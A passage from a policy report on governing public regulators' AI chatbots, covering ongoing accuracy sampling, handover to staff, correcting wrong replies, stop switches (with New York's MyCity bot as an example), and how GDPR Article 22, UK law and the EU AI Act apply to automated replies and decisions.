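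The sampling has to continue, because a chatbot's accuracy can vary from day to day. Fact-checkers at Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five popular chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right, but some chatbots were correct about a fact on one day and wrong on another. These chatbots draw on more than a regulator's approved pages, so they may make errors more often than a narrower tool would. Still, passing one test is weak evidence that a chatbot will be accurate three months later. Staff should also test whole conversations, because asking one question at a time would miss errors caused by earlier messages. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users that the chatbot interprets new questions in the light of earlier messages, and that clearing these when the subject changes makes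 the answers more accurate.

People also need a way to reach a member of staff, and several public chatbots opened without one. GOV.UK Chat can't yet hand a user over to an adviser, although GDS is working on it. FedScoop's *VA launches AI helpdesk chatbot, with plans for expansion later this year* reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs' chatbot can't either, but that the department plans to add live agents. Singapore's government told CNA that its chatbot does not replace officers, who will deal with complicated or personal questions (*Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*). Access to staff matters more at a regulator, because people may be close to a deadline. Each automated reply should show how to reach a person, and the date of someone's first message should count for any deadline, even if the chatbot misunderstood the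 message.

Once the office knows that a reply was wrong, it should correct it for everyone who received it. To do that, it needs a record of each reply with the template, the source passage and the version of the system, so that staff can find everyone else who got the same sentence. The office then has to write to them and reopen any deadline they missed because of the error. It can't do this if the chatbot doesn't identify its users. The veterans' chatbot collects no identifying information, so the department could only post a general notice. GOV.UK Chat requires an account with an email address, which would at least make a direct correction possible. LITRG advises users to take screenshots, which in effect asks the public to keep the records.

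Organizations may also be liable for what their chatbots tell people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that New York's commissioner for small businesses said "That can't happen to government," alluding to that incident, when he discussed the city's own bot.

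The final control is a stop switch, which New York City was long unwilling to use on its MyCity bot. By April 2024 the city knew that the bot was giving illegal advice, but the mayor at the time, Eric Adams, defended it and promised improvements. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, had taken it down by 4 February 2026, 22 months later. Mamdani called the bot "functionally unusable" but presented its closure as a budget saving, putting its cost at around half a million dollars. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the whole MyCity project was poorly managed. The city had spent $100 million on it.

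Before launch, an office can write down what will trigger switching off automated replies and name the person who must do it. The trigger might be four serious errors in a weekly sample of 100 for general information, but one error should be enough for anything that affects a person's rights. Staff should be able to switch off replies on a single topic, so that they are less reluctant to act, and the office needs people to answer those messages instead. If 6,000 replies a month depend on the software and nobody has time to take them over, managers will find reasons to leave it on. New York passed a law requiring an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, with a procedure for complaints and corrective action, by June 2026. In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign that the office existed.

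GOV.UK Chat, by contrast, is growing. It opened quietly to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and officially on 14 May, by which time more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) by the Government Digital Service (GDS). GDS reported the same level of performance as in its pilot. If it had answered every question and 90% of the answers were accurate, about 1,500 would have been inaccurate or incomplete.

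### When the law requires a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public regulator will usually have to rely on the last exception. Rejecting a consumer's complaint may well count as such a decision, particularly if it ends the person's right to a remedy, but sending an acknowledgement or general information does not.

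The regulation protects only living people, so a self-employed trader who receives an automated charge could rely on it, but a company can't. Companies depend on ordinary administrative law, which typically lets them see the accusation and answer it. If a European regulator copied a system like Colombia's, the regulation would not protect the companies it charged.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person makes the final call. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use to decide on loans. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned two separate companies, and the Court has not applied it to a tool inside a regulator's office. But the reasoning fits a technician who rejects nearly every complaint that scores below a threshold.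 Automation bias can lead technicians to follow the score even when they are free to disagree, so the office should record how often its reviewers depart from the score and why.

The UK has moved away from the EU rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, lets organisations make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and just clicking "approve" is unlikely to qualify as such involvement. The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, such as health information. This could matter a great deal for complaints, because people often mention illness when explaining a missed payment.

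Regulators may also have to give reasons. Portugal's constitution requires them for administrative acts that affect people's rights or legally protected interests. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but statutes and the courts often require them in particular cases. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the system actually applied. An explanation that a language model writes afterwards may sound adequate without describing how the system reached its result. Officials should not sign a decision if they can't state the grounds for it without consulting the software.

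The EU's AI Act adds two sets of duties, which start on different dates. One, in Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It covers a regulator's chatbot and, on a natural reading, a tool that exchanges emails with consumers by itself. It does not clearly cover a draft that a technician edits and sends. The duty applies to the system's provider. A regulator counts as a provider if it has a chatbot built and runs it under its own name.

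Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to understand, override and stop a system, and it identifies automation bias as a risk. It applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. That list does not include sorting complaints or answering general questions. The closest entries cover tools that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, and tools that help courts apply the law to facts, including similar use in alternative dispute resolution. An ombudsman's system that proposes who should win a binding dispute could therefore be high-risk, while a program that routes complaints to the right team probably is not. The Act also exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people.

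Article 14 would therefore not apply to most tools like the Banco de Portugal's, even after December 2027. If the bank sent Alya's answers to individual customers without anyone reading them first, Article 50 would probably require it to disclose the use of AI, and Article 22 of the GDPR would apply only to replies that amounted to significant decisions. Neither law would set a maximum error rate for other replies.
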